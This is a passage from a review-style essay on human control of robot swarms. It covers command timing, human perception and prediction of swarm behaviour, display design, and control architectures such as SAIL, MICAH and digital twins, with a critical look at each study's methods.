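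Sycara applies the theory to a swarm that is forming one shape when the operator wants another. In one case, the best time to give the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later command brought all the robots there.

The risk in the 2012 experiment was also that the swarm would split. Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. The operator broadcast a heading, but every robot misjudged it by a random amount. To correct these errors, each robot averaged its heading with its neighbours' headings every two seconds.

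Suppose the operator orders three robots to go north. Robot A heads 30 degrees to the left of north (−30), B heads north (0), and C heads 60 degrees to the right (+60). B can sense both A and C, but A and C can sense only B.

1. After two seconds, A averages −30 and 0 to get −15, B averages all three headings to get 10, and C averages 0 and 60 to get 30. The spread has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees.
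2. After four seconds, the headings are −2.5, 8.3 and 20, a spread of 22.5 degrees.
3. After six seconds, they are 2.9, 8.6 and 14.2, a spread of about 11 degrees.

The robots end up travelling together, about 9 degrees off course. If an operator notices this after four seconds and repeats the order, every robot gets a new error and the averaging has to start again. While their headings differ, the robots drift apart, and because they can sense each other only within 4 metres, repeated corrections can break up the swarm.

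In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. Participants gave fewer commands than they did without a delay, 17.8 on average against 27.8, and their swarms were better connected. The connectivity measure, which falls to zero when a swarm splits, averaged 0.111 with the delay and 0.084 without it. However, participants found fewer targets with the delay, 16.7 against 19.9. The experiment supports the claim that waiting keeps a swarm together, but it does not show that waiting improves the search, because the delay also left operators with outdated information.

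People can learn when to wait. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had participants watch a swarm move into one formation and choose when to order a second. Participants learned to approximate the best time, and displays showing the variables behind the robots' coordination could improve their performance. Kolling reports evidence that trained and expert operators learned to wait even when they could not see the whole swarm. Seeing the whole swarm in the first trial did not speed up their learning. The formation task had a single command and a known goal, so researchers could calculate the best time and compare participants' choices with it, but an operator searching for survivors has no known best time to learn from.

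### Collective states, span and persistence

Brown and colleagues propose two "invariants", regularities they expect to hold across many kinds of swarm. One is that people perceive and manage a swarm through stable collective states, such as a flock or a torus. This stability would also let the operator leave the swarm alone for a while.

In their simulations, an operator could also move a swarm between these states through stakeholders. Attracting the stakeholders to a point turned a flock into a torus, while steering their headings worked better for turning a torus into a flock. When the simulated operator steered headings to make a torus, the stakeholders often circled in opposite directions, which kept the torus from forming properly. It formed after the operator stopped influencing them, another example of neglect benevolence.

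The most direct test with people asked 33 participants to steer four flocks at once while seeing only one at a time. Each flock had to stay within 5 degrees of a target heading that kept drifting. Brown and colleagues predicted how many flocks a person could manage, a number called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{observation time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a flock stays on course unattended. Observation time is how long the operator needs to judge its heading, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it. In the easiest condition, the formula predicted 19.25 / 5.5 + 1 = 4.5, or four whole flocks. Participants kept an average of 2.93 on course for at least half the time. In the hardest condition, the formula predicted one flock and the average was 0.51. The formula ranked the two conditions correctly but overestimated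 how many flocks people could keep on course. These results show that people can manage flocks as units, but not that they naturally perceive swarms that way.

The other invariant is a trade-off between span (the number of robots the operator observes or influences) and persistence (how long the operator has to keep doing so). In a trial with eight people, a flock of 100 turned at an average of 4.94 degrees per second with 70 stakeholders and 2.96 with 40. The same trade-off applies to observation. Estimating a flock's heading to within 5 degrees took about 0.2 seconds with 20 visible robots and 7.2 seconds with two.

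An operator whose poor link reaches only a few robots needs more observation in total. Watching 20 robots for 0.2 seconds adds up to 4 robot-seconds, but watching two for 7.2 seconds adds up to 14.4. With very few robots, some changes may be impossible however long the operator persists. A leader that attracts its neighbours causes the opposite problem, because more and more robots gather around it and a torus eventually collapses into a flock.

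The evidence for this trade-off is consistent but narrow, because it comes from simulated robots moving on a flat plane, mostly under similar rules of attraction, alignment and repulsion. The 33-person study also reduced the number of visible robots and the number of stakeholders together, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing less from the effect of controlling less. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their early attempts to build a formal theory of span and persistence were inconclusive.

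## Can people recognise and predict what a swarm is doing?

To steer a swarm, people need to recognise and predict its behaviour. Walker tested both abilities in three experiments with simulated swarms. People first watched a swarm, then predicted its movements, and then steered it. A fourth experiment concerned trust.

### Recognising a behaviour among random movement

For the first experiment, Walker recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched 24 videos, up to 20 seconds long, of 2,048 robots. Six videos showed rendezvous, six showed flocking, six showed dispersion, and in the other six every robot moved at random. In the videos of the three behaviours, some robots moved at random and ignored their neighbours. Walker treated these as noise and adjusted their share according to the viewer's answers.

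Each behaviour started at 50 per cent noise. After a correct answer, the noise in the next video of that behaviour rose halfway from its current level to 100 per cent. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back to 50 per cent. Someone who was always right would see 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75, 96.9 and 98.4 per cent noise. At 98.4 per cent, only 32 of the 2,048 robots follow the rules.

In the experiment described in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), the highest noise level at which people recognised a behaviour averaged 85.4 per cent. Rendezvous was easier to recognise than flocking or dispersion. People who watched for longer did better only with flocking, where viewing time accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in scores. This could be because a flock needs time to align, but viewers chose how long to watch, and those who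 watched for longer may have been better at the task anyway.

At 85.4 per cent noise, about 299 robots are still following the rules. In a swarm of 40, the same percentage would leave six. Walker did not vary the size of the swarm, so the experiment cannot show whether people need a certain share or a certain number of the robots to follow the rules.

Lucky guesses may also have raised the average, because a right guess counts as recognition. A viewer who recognises a behaviour at up to 80 per cent noise, and above that picks at random from the three behaviours and "no behaviour", would be right at 50 and 75 per cent and have to guess at 87.5. If that guess was wrong, the noise would fall to 68.75 per cent, where the viewer would be right again, and then rise to 84.4 per cent, where the viewer would have to guess a second time. The chance of at least one right guess in two is 1 − (3/4)² =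 44 per cent.

The scoring is also flawed because Walker assumed that a viewer's last correct answer was the one at the highest noise level. If both guesses in the example are wrong, the viewer's last correct answer is at 67.2 per cent, even though they had already answered correctly at 75 per cent.

People correctly identified videos of purely random movement less often than videos of any of the three real behaviours. A tendency to see patterns everywhere would produce this result, and it would also have helped them on the 18 videos that did contain a behaviour. Walker does not report how often people named each behaviour when there was none, so it is unclear how much of their success came from recognising the behaviours and how much from a readiness to see one. An operator might mistake robots that have lost contact and are wandering aimlessly for robots carrying out an order.

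### What people see when they look at a swarm

Several of Walker's participants said they had unfocused their eyes and waited for a pattern to emerge. This fits what psychologists know about how people track moving objects. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, a summary of research for the US Army, people can follow about three to five separate objects at once. They tend to see larger groups as a single ensemble and can quickly estimate its average properties.

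Walker had expected people to do well because humans are very good at recognising living movement. A dozen points of light on a person's joints are enough for others to see that the person is walking. In *Motion perception of biological swarms* (2015), Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues tested whether this ability extends to swarms. Sixteen students tried to tell apart clips of a real school of 256 fish, each drawn as a dot. They were right three times out of four even when 93 per cent of the dots were noise. When the researchers shifted each fish's path at random, which destroyed the pattern of the group, the students could tolerate only 82 per cent noise. The noise dots moved far more slowly than the average fish, which probably made the fish easier to pick out.

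In a second experiment, four experienced observers judged the direction of movement. They tolerated 88 per cent noise for fish, 86 per cent for dots moving in a spiral and 94 per cent for dots that formed a rotating square. If people had a special mechanism for seeing the structure of a swarm, the observers should have tolerated about as much noise for the fish as for the square, but they tolerated only slightly more than for the spiral. Seiffert and colleagues concluded that people see a swarm as one overall movement, and suggested that showing an operator this movement could work just as well as showing every individual. Two of the four observers were authors or collaborators, so the evidence for this is thin.

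People also disagree about what counts as a swarm. In *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (2018), 30 people watched 144 simulations of 100 moving particles and decided whether each looked like life-like swarming. The share who answered "swarming" ranged from about 5 to 90 per cent across the simulations, and some people gave that answer much more often than others. Most people saw swarming when the particles followed attraction alone, attraction and repulsion, or attraction, repulsion and alignment, and they were more likely to see it when the particles moved faster. Participants were judging against a loose, everyday description, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would recognise a behaviour that had been defined for them.

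### Predicting where the swarm will end up

In Walker's second experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots perform one behaviour for 30 seconds. At any point, they could use a touch screen to draw the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and revise it as often as they liked. Each person completed 24 trials, two for every combination of three behaviours and four displays.

To score a prediction, Walker compared two areas. $H_u$ is the convex hull of the participant's drawing, the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around it, and $H_r$ is the convex hull of the robots' final positions. The score is the area that the two shapes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

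$$A = \frac{|H_u \cap H_r|}{|H_u \cup H_r|}$$

A perfect drawing scores 100 per cent, and one that misses the swarm completely scores zero. The average scores were:

| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

To see how large an error a score of 40 per cent represents, suppose the swarm ends up as a square 10 metres wide and the participant draws a square of the right size 4.3 metres too far east. The squares share an area of 5.7 × 10 = 57 square metres and together cover 200 − 57 = 143 square metres, so the score is 57/143, or 40 per cent. A square drawn in the right place would get the same score if it were 6.3 or 15.8 metres wide.

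A small error in judging a flock's direction can cause such a miss. The robots in this experiment had a top speed of 1 metre per second, so a flock could travel up to 30 metres in a trial. Over that distance, misjudging its heading by about 8 degrees puts the drawing 4.3 metres off. The robots started out facing in random directions, so they had little common heading early in a trial. This probably explains why flocking had the lowest early score.

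Dispersion may be no easier to predict than the other two behaviours, despite its high score, because the measure favours large swarms. If both squares have width $s$ and the drawing is a distance $d$ to one side, the score is $(s-d)/(s+d)$. An error of 2 metres gives 82 per cent for a swarm 20 metres wide but 43 per cent for one 5 metres wide. Dispersing robots cover a large area, while flocks and gatherings are compact. Walker had predicted that rendezvous would score highest and offered this effect as a possible reason why it did not.

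A score also means little without a baseline. The robots started in a box 24 metres wide. If they gathered into a square 15 metres wide in the middle of it, someone who traced the box would score 15²/24² = 39 per cent without predicting anything. Walker compared the behaviours and displays with one another but not with a simple rule such as tracing the box.

The results look more certain than they are because the analysis treated each prediction as an independent observation. The reported statistics imply 1,654 predictions, or about 2.7 per trial. Predictions in the same trial come from the same person, concern the same final shape and are often corrections of earlier ones. If scores within a trial have a correlation of 0.5, for example, 1,654 predictions provide only as much information as about 900 independent ones. People who revised often also had more influence on the averages. A safer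 analysis would give each person one average score per condition and compare those. The large differences between behaviours would probably remain, but differences of a few points between displays might not.

The participants were beginners who had done three practice trials, and each swarm kept to a single behaviour. Trained operators might predict better, as some people in the timing experiments learned to do. A swarm that changed its behaviour halfway through, or split around an obstacle, would presumably be harder to predict.

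### Replacing 256 robots with an ellipse

The four displays in the experiment differed in how much of the swarm they showed. The full-information display showed every robot's position and heading. The summary display showed a cross at the swarm's centre and two ellipses, one around all the robots and one around the middle half of them. The other two displays showed only a sample of the robots. One showed up to eight on the outer edge, and the other showed a variable number spread evenly through the swarm.

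| Display | Values sent per update | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre and ellipses | 34 | 51.2% |
| Edge sample | up to 16 | 45.5% |
| Scattered sample | varies | 46.9% |

Full information takes three values per robot (two coordinates and a heading), or 256 × 3 = 768 values for 256 robots. The summary uses eight points for each of two ellipses, with two coordinates per point and two more for the centre, which makes 2 × 8 × 2 + 2 = 34 values. This is about 96 per cent fewer, and the saving grows with the swarm. For 2,000 robots, full information would take 6,000 values and the summary still only 34. These figures cover only the link to the operator. The robots must also exchange messages among themselves to find the points that define an ellipse.

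*The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, the conference paper on this experiment, says that people predicted as accurately from the summary as from full information. The experiment found no significant difference between the two, which does not show that they are equal. But predictions from the summary scored slightly higher, so there is no sign that people gained anything from seeing every robot.

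Walker suggests that the ellipses preserve the swarm's overall shape and position, which people would have to work out from a sample. However, the task favoured the ellipses, because participants had to draw an outline and the display already contained one. In early predictions, the best display also seemed to depend on the behaviour. The summary did better than the scattered sample for rendezvous (37.5 against 31.7 per cent), while full information did better than both samples for dispersion.

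The summary has a weakness that this experiment was unlikely to expose. Walker placed the cross halfway between the swarm's outermost coordinates, not at the robots' average position. A single robot 40 metres beyond the eastern edge would therefore move the cross 20 metres east and stretch the outer ellipse. The inner ellipse would hardly change, so an attentive operator might notice the mismatch between the two. A divided flock, like the one in the factory, would be harder to spot.

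### Steering with the same displays

In Walker's third experiment, 21 people used the displays to steer a simulated flock of 256 robots to a goal 80 metres away through a field of 20 randomly placed obstacles. They could set a new heading or switch the flock to a compact mode, which made it less likely to break up. This mode raised the cohesion weight from 1.0 to 1.25 but cut the top speed from 2 to 1.5 metres per second. Each person completed 12 trials, three with each display. The simulation paused three times per trial so that the participant could draw the swarm's current outline and average heading.

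People predicted outlines most accurately with full information and the summary. Full information was also best for judging the heading, which the summary did not show directly. When steering, people took longest to reach the goal with the edge sample. Times with the other three displays did not differ significantly, so the scattered sample was good enough for steering even though it was worse for predicting outlines. Walker also reports that the edge sample led to longer routes, but the result (p = 0.063) is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

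People who knew more precisely where the swarm was and where it was heading reached the goal only slightly faster. The accuracy of the outlines accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in completion time (r² = 0.05), and so did the accuracy of the headings. This may be partly because the obstacles were random and some courses were longer than others. A rough idea of the swarm's position may also be enough to steer it towards a large target.

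Walker asked these participants to draw where the swarm was at the moment of the pause, not where it would be later. The experiment therefore does not show whether operators who predict a swarm better also control it better.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which displays helped them. In the prediction experiment, most people preferred full information, although it made them no more accurate than the summary did. In the steering experiment, participants ranked the scattered sample last but performed worse with the edge sample, and their rankings did not correlate with their performance.

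### Errors in judging the centre and the timing

*Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019) found a systematic error in how people judge the centre of a swarm, a task they ought to be good at if they see the swarm as an ensemble. Participants saw groups of triangles that stood for robots. When a group was still, the judged centre shifted towards the point where the triangles appeared to be heading if that point was inside the group, and away from it if it was outside.

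Participants also had to predict where the centre of a moving group would be. They did better when the group followed a wave-like path than when it followed a parabola, and better when all the triangles moved in lockstep than when they followed a leader.

A later series of experiments did not confirm the advantage of lockstep. In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues (2023) had people follow a group of triangles until it disappeared from view and then click to estimate its hidden movement. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, 24 people took part, and each saw both lockstep and leader-following groups on straight, curved and wave-like paths. Whether the group had a leader made little difference. People underestimated the time and placed the group less accurately when its path was complex. Their eyes followed the group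 most closely on curved paths, but their clicks followed a different pattern, so watching closely did not guarantee a good prediction.

The two sets of experiments differed in their paths and procedures, so it isn't clear why their results on leaders conflict. Both used small groups moving along smooth paths, without the stragglers and splits of a real flock.

These errors matter most when the operator loses sight of the swarm, for instance when the radio link drops. An operator who underestimates how long the swarm needs to travel will expect it too early, and may send a correction to a swarm that is on schedule. A marked centre, like the cross in Walker's summary display, could remove the bias in judging position while the link works, but it would not help the operator judge timing after the link drops.

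### Recognising a swarm from a few robots

An operator with a poor link may receive data from only a few robots. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, investigated whether such data is enough to distinguish a flock from a rotating torus. The observer was a computer program, so the results show what information is available but not how people interpret it.

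The program needs only two facts about each robot $i$ in the sample $S$: its number of neighbours, $d_i$, and how fast it is turning, $\omega_i$. Robots in a flock are packed closely and travel fairly straight, while those in a torus have fewer neighbours and keep turning. From training data, the program learns how common each value is in each behaviour $b$. It then picks the behaviour that makes the observations most probable:

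$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_b\; P(b)\prod_{i \in S} P(d_i \mid b)\,P(\omega_i \mid b)$$

As an invented example, suppose that a swarm is initially equally likely to be in a torus or a flock, and one robot reports few neighbours and a steady turn. The probability of few neighbours is 0.6 in a torus and 0.1 in a flock, and the probability of a steady turn is 0.7 in a torus and 0.2 in a flock. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the torus and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 for the flock, so the program chooses the torus. The robot does not need to know its position to report either fact.

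In simulations with 100 robots, the program was highly accurate after the swarm had settled for 90 seconds, even with data from a single robot. After only five seconds, it did extremely badly. Many swarms first stretched out like a flock and then formed a torus. Swarms that did become flocks were also stretched out at first, which left each robot with few neighbours and made the program mistake them for a torus. Walker's participants had similar trouble with young flocks, so part of their difficulty may come from how the swarm behaves rather than from human perception.

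The program's accuracy also depended on how distinct the behaviours were. In a second swarm model, where the torus had no large hole in the middle, the program needed repeated data from more than ten robots to reach high accuracy, and most of its errors came from classifying flocks as tori.

Brown and Goodrich identify a conflict between control and prediction. They measure the uncertainty about which behaviour will emerge by its entropy:

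$$H = \sum_b p(b)\log_2\frac{1}{p(b)}$$

Here $p(b)$ is the probability of behaviour $b$. If a flock and a torus are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two behaviours. If one has a probability of 90 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Brown and Goodrich recommend settings near the maximum, because those make it easiest for an operator to switch the swarm between behaviours by influencing a few robots. But at those settings, knowing how the swarm usually behaves doesn't help the operator guess what it will do next, and recognising the current behaviour becomes more important.

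Brown and colleagues' proposed theory of collective states holds only if people can also recognise what a swarm is doing from a few of its robots. The closest test of this is Walker's edge sample, in which participants saw at most eight of 256 robots. Their predictions scored five points lower than when all the robots were visible. This loss is modest, but participants were drawing outlines and did not have to name the behaviour.

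### When real robots replace the simulation

All of these experiments took place on screens. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, examined what changes with physical robots, using three swarms from a series of public performances in Montreal: tabletop robots 2 centimetres across, small flying robots in cages, and wheeled robots with arms, about as large as a person. They distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between a swarm's behaviour in simulation and on real hardware, from the perceptual gap, which is the difference between how the real robots are organised and how an observer thinks they are.

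The three swarms ran the same behaviour programs. In Fireworks, a behaviour in which the robots repeatedly gather and scatter, the human-sized robots completed a cycle in 7.6 seconds, the tabletop robots in 12.0 and the flying robots in 26.9. Much of this difference came from the speed of the robots' control loops, because the program times a cycle in loop steps, about 158 per cycle. At 21 steps per second, the human-sized robots would take about 7.5 seconds, and at 5.9 steps per second, the flying robots would take about 26.8.

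In Pursuit, each robot follows the same kind of one-bit rule as the robots in Vega and Nowzari's circle. All three swarms formed circles, but an orbit took the tabletop robots about 8 seconds and the flying robots about 100. The flying robots also circled less cleanly. Their speed around the centre was only about one and a half times their speed towards or away from it, compared with about seven times for the tabletop robots.

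An operator who had practised on a simulation could therefore recognise Fireworks on real robots and still misjudge when they would next scatter. Software can also miss a behaviour. The usual measures of a swarm's order detect whether robots share a heading, as in a flock, or rotate together, as in a torus. Robots in Fireworks do neither, so Imran and colleagues had to add a measure of movement towards and away from the centre to detect it.

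Their evidence on the perceptual gap is more limited. After three performances, 54 people rated each swarm on 11 statements, including ones about sympathy, hostility and whether its movements had meaning. The odds of a higher rating for meaning were about four times as great for the tabletop robots as for either of the other swarms. Spectators often compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells or schools of fish, and described them as cooperating. They also found meaning in the human-sized robots, but some of their interpretations were threatening, such as aggressive machines and territorial control.

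Imran and colleagues state that the questionnaire did not test whether people correctly identified what a swarm was doing, so it cannot measure the perceptual gap as they define it. The swarms also differed in size, sound, costume and staging, any of which could have affected the ratings. In these performances, every robot could receive data from every other robot in its group, which would not be possible in a large swarm outdoors.

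## What would a control system built for transparency contain?

The experiments described so far mostly tested one display or one control method at a time, but a working system has to combine them. It must collect the robots' reports, determine what the group is doing, choose what to show the operator, and turn the operator's reply into commands the robots can act on. An architecture is a plan of the parts that do these jobs and what passes between them. Researchers have proposed several architectures for swarms but have tested few of them with people.

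### From transparency to trust

Hepworth and colleagues propose the HST3-Architecture. They argue that transparency, in their umbrella sense, contributes to situation awareness, which in turn supports effective and trustworthy teamwork between people and swarms. The paper's abstract mentions no implementation or test with operators.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, also put situation awareness between transparency and trust. They argue that explanations are not enough because operators must also judge whether the system can perform correctly in the current circumstances. An operator in the factory might know every flocking rule and still trust the flock too much because the screen doesn't show that the rubble ahead is wider than the robots' range.

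However, trust probably depends more on the robots themselves than on transparency. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, cites meta-analyses in which the robots' performance and attributes influenced trust the most. A transparent architecture can help operators judge how far to rely on a swarm, but it cannot make up for poor performance.

### A loop that adjusts to the operator

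*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) surveys the measures that software could use to adjust a swarm and its interface during a mission. It sorts them into five groups, called MICAH, and illustrates them with a swarm that must keep revisiting a set of checkpoints while the operator steers some of the robots directly.

| Group of indicators | Example from the patrol |
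|---|---|
| Mission performance | checkpoints reached in time, average time between visits |
| Interaction | how robots steered by the operator perform compared with the rest |
| Mission complexity | number of separate subgroups, current level of autonomy |
| Automation level | how well the robots stay aligned and together |
| Human cognitive state | the operator's workload |

The loop has four steps. Sensors gather data on the operator, the swarm and the mission. Software converts the data into indicators. A controller uses the indicators to decide what to change, then makes the change. It can alter the swarm's settings or autonomy, the control method, the style of interaction or the display. For example, if the operator seems overloaded, the controller gives the swarm more autonomy so that the operator can concentrate on the most critical task.

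The choice of indicator determines what the loop can detect. When the flock in the factory divides, the number of subgroups rises from one to two. Another measure in the survey, borrowed from fish research, counts stragglers that are at least five body lengths from any other member. That count would stay at zero after the split as long as every robot had a close neighbor in its own group.

More autonomy would not help here, because the robots have no rule for finding a group they cannot sense. Hussein and colleagues distinguish automation, the capacity to do a task, from autonomy, the freedom to decide, and warn that giving a machine more freedom than capacity is risky. A controller that responded only to the operator's workload would run this risk.

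It also has to measure workload without interrupting. The NASA-TLX questionnaire is no use for this, so Hussein and colleagues suggest brain activity, including the index

$$E = 20 \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ are the strengths of the brain's electrical activity in three frequency bands. In one experiment that they review, a computer used this index to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Participants performed better and reported less workload than the control groups did. That supports one component of the loop, in a task without a swarm. The survey did not build or test the loop as a whole.

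An adaptive loop may make a swarm harder to predict, because the operator must also anticipate the controller. If the display changes and the robots start making more of their own decisions, the operator may not know whether the mission or the software caused the change. Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes can be inappropriate or annoying. They favour "mixed-initiative" control, in which the operator can intervene in the controller's decisions.

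### A translation layer between people and robots

van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO presented at NATO, leave the robots' task software largely alone and add a layer between it and the operator. They call it SAIL, the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer. Its modules exchange messages in a purpose-built language, HATCL. Each message has a type, such as inform, query, request, propose, accept or reject, and names the shared vocabulary that defines its terms.

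"Semantic anchors" connect these messages to variables in the robots' programs. Suppose an operator forbids left turns. In one robot, the anchor might set a variable called `tl_permitted` to false. Another robot might have no such variable but choose its route from a map that rates how desirable each position is, so the anchor would lower the ratings of positions to the robot's left.

The operator can also make work agreements, which require or forbid a robot to do something under stated conditions. A drone might have to report any potentially hostile target, or keep away from a village. Ordinary orders are also open to discussion. If a drone is ordered back to base but lacks the battery power to get there, it should report the problem instead of trying and failing.

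According to van Diggelen and colleagues, developers can add SAIL to a system that is already in use. Longo argues that designing for explainability from the start is far easier than adding it later, because the way a system merges its sensor data determines what the interface can explain. SAIL's own example supports Longo, since the first robot had no `tl_permitted` variable and a developer had to rewrite its program before the anchor could work. In the TNO memo *Connecting AI and HMT innovations*, Haije, van der Waa and Veltman (2021) concede that a rebuilt version of SAIL still requires some change to the robots' software.

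The 2018 paper describes a prototype with a simulated swarm of surveillance drones around a military compound, but reports no test with participants. When nothing is wrong, the commander sees little more than a round avatar that represents the swarm. Camera feeds open when the drones find something suspicious and close once the commander has dealt with it. This keeps workload low, but the commander knows little about the situation when a problem arises. The design also depends on the software recognising a problem. When the flock in the factory divides, all forty robots are working normally, so a system that looked only for faults in individual robots would give no alert.

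### The divided flock, from sensors to screen and back

The prototype's modules could handle the divided flock as follows. The flock and the details of the messages are invented.

1. Each robot radios its position to a program at the operator's station. The program puts robots in the same group if they are within 10 metres of each other or if a chain of robots connects them. It finds groups of 25 and 15.
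2. A semantic anchor turns this result into an "inform" message that the flock has divided.
3. One module rates how relevant the news is. It gives a higher rating if the operator has asked to hear about splits.
4. A second module estimates how busy the operator is and what he or she already knows. This operator is not busy and last saw a single flock.
5. A third module weighs the value of the news against the effort of taking it in. It chooses a spoken alert and a map of both groups.
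6. The operator asks the groups to reunite north of the rubble. The robots have no command for this, so an anchor appoints a leader in each group and gives the leaders headings that converge.
7. The swarm's software accepts the request, or rejects it because the eastern robots' batteries are too low.
8. As the robots turn, their new positions go back to the program in the first step. It reports a single flock again once a robot from one group comes within 10 metres of a robot from the other.

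The first step is the hardest, and SAIL does not supply it. Haije and colleagues treat a whole swarm of drones as one agent with one connection to their server, so other software must first combine the drones' reports. Their version has 15 kinds of "inform" message, such as location, battery status and current plan, but none for reporting that a group has divided. A developer would have to define one.

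The single connection also causes problems when the swarm replies. If the western robots receive the request and the eastern ones do not, the swarm's software might still accept on behalf of all forty, and the operator would wait for a reunion that only one group was attempting. The rebuilt server sends a "not understood" message when a connection fails to respond in time, but it cannot detect when only some of the robots sharing a connection fail to respond. The interface should therefore show which robots have confirmed the request and, separately, which have begun to turn.

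The operator in this example learns that the flock has divided, but not why or what will happen next. Van Diggelen and colleagues list explanation among the functions a team of people and machines needs, but left it out of the prototype. The rebuilt version also has no way yet to trace a decision back through earlier messages. Haije and colleagues had not tested add-on modules, such as one that measures workload.

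### A working copy of the swarm

A digital twin is a software copy of a physical system that is kept up to date with incoming data. In *Enabling trustworthiness in human-swarm systems through a digital twin*, Soorati, Naiseh and colleagues at the University of Southampton interviewed experienced drone operators about trust and surveyed swarm experts about explanations. They then presented a disaster management platform that they say can meet the resulting requirements.

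*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes HARIS, a Southampton simulator that can serve as a digital twin when connected to real drones. By default, five simulated drones search 12 places for casualties. They divide up the places among themselves with a decentralised method designed to minimise total energy use. The operator watches them on a single map and can reassign them by hand. A drone's camera image sharpens as it approaches a place, and if the operator can tell early whether there is a casualty, the drone doesn't have to fly the rest of the way.

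The simulator's score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. An operator who classifies all 12 places correctly in six minutes scores 2 × 1 = 2. One who classifies them in four and a half minutes but gets only nine right also scores 2 (2.67 × 0.75), although the three mistakes might be people left behind. The score measures how much the operator adds to the search, so an operator could score well by recognising casualties without understanding how the drones divide their work.

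The design drew on a study with 100 online participants, interviews with six drone pilots and a survey of 26 swarm experts. Hunt and colleagues expected people to improve on the autonomous swarm's score, but their paper doesn't report any results from participants.

In *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins*, Nguyen, Hussein and colleagues write that most methods for controlling large swarms come from simple simulations and offer no guidance on moving to the real world. They propose digital twins and an adaptive framework to close this gap. But a twin is accurate only while its data is current. If the eastern robots lost radio contact, a twin could keep moving their virtual copies north according to the flocking rules, and the operator might mistake this guess for an observation. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), which describes a twin for air and ground robots,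 addresses part of the problem with rules that stop the software from merging outdated or conflicting reports. It also makes every mission traceable to the observations behind it.

### Does oversight require central control?

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, argue that a swarm should have a central command node wherever failure could cost lives or damage critical infrastructure. Their argument depends on the kind of oversight a mission needs. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without their decision, and "on the loop" if it can proceed alone but the person can still change what it does. Supervision on the loop can be synchronous (in real time), asynchronous (through periodic reviews that affect only later actions) or anticipatory (through limits set in advance).

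They consider it virtually impossible to keep a person in the loop of a decentralised swarm, and regard such swarms as poorly suited to real-time supervision, because operators cannot easily follow or influence the emergent behaviour of many robots at once. Periodic reviews and advance limits remain possible. A central node, by contrast, has the whole mission in view, so it can give reasons for its decisions, and its decisions are easier to reproduce and audit. They rate the designs like this:

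| Measure | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human integration | Low | Low | High |
| Predictability | Low | Medium | High |
| Adaptability | Low | High | High |
| Efficiency | Medium | High | High |
| Communication robustness | High | High | Medium, with backup systems |
| Fault tolerance | High | High | Medium, with backup systems |

According to the paper's abstract, centralised designs with backups win on every measure, but they trail on two of the six in this table. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich ran no experiment, and the ratings are qualitative judgements from earlier comparisons. It is also unclear which design the high rating for human integration applies to. To protect against losing the central node, they recommend spare command nodes and a mesh network, but also delegated decisions and local autonomy. The last two bring the design close to a hybrid, which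 they rate low on human integration.

HARIS is a counterexample to the strongest claim against decentralised control. Its drones allocate tasks without a central planner, yet the operator can reassign a drone in real time or make the final judgement about what its camera has found. This is easy with five drones but would be much harder with five hundred. The objection to decentralised control is therefore strongest for large swarms in which a person must approve each important action.

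Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also expect operators of decentralised swarms to lose situation awareness because they would have to deal with individual vehicles. Some interfaces do require this, but operators can also steer a whole flock by switching its behaviour or guiding a few leaders. Central control makes real-time supervision easier, but people are bad at such supervision. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich themselves note that people struggle to stay alert while passively monitoring a system, and that a sudden jump from idleness to urgent work can impair their performance.

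Decentralised control has practical advantages that are hard to match with a central node. Abbass and Hunjet (2021), in *Smart Shepherding*, point out that robots with simple local rules can react quickly, run on small processors, use less energy and put less load on the radio network. If the fifteen eastern robots lost contact with a central planner, they would receive no new instructions, but with local rules they would keep their spacing and continue north. Haije and colleagues admit that SAIL's central server makes it more brittle than a decentralised version would be. However, Abbass and Hunjet warn that interactions between rule-following agents can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

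### Central information, local control

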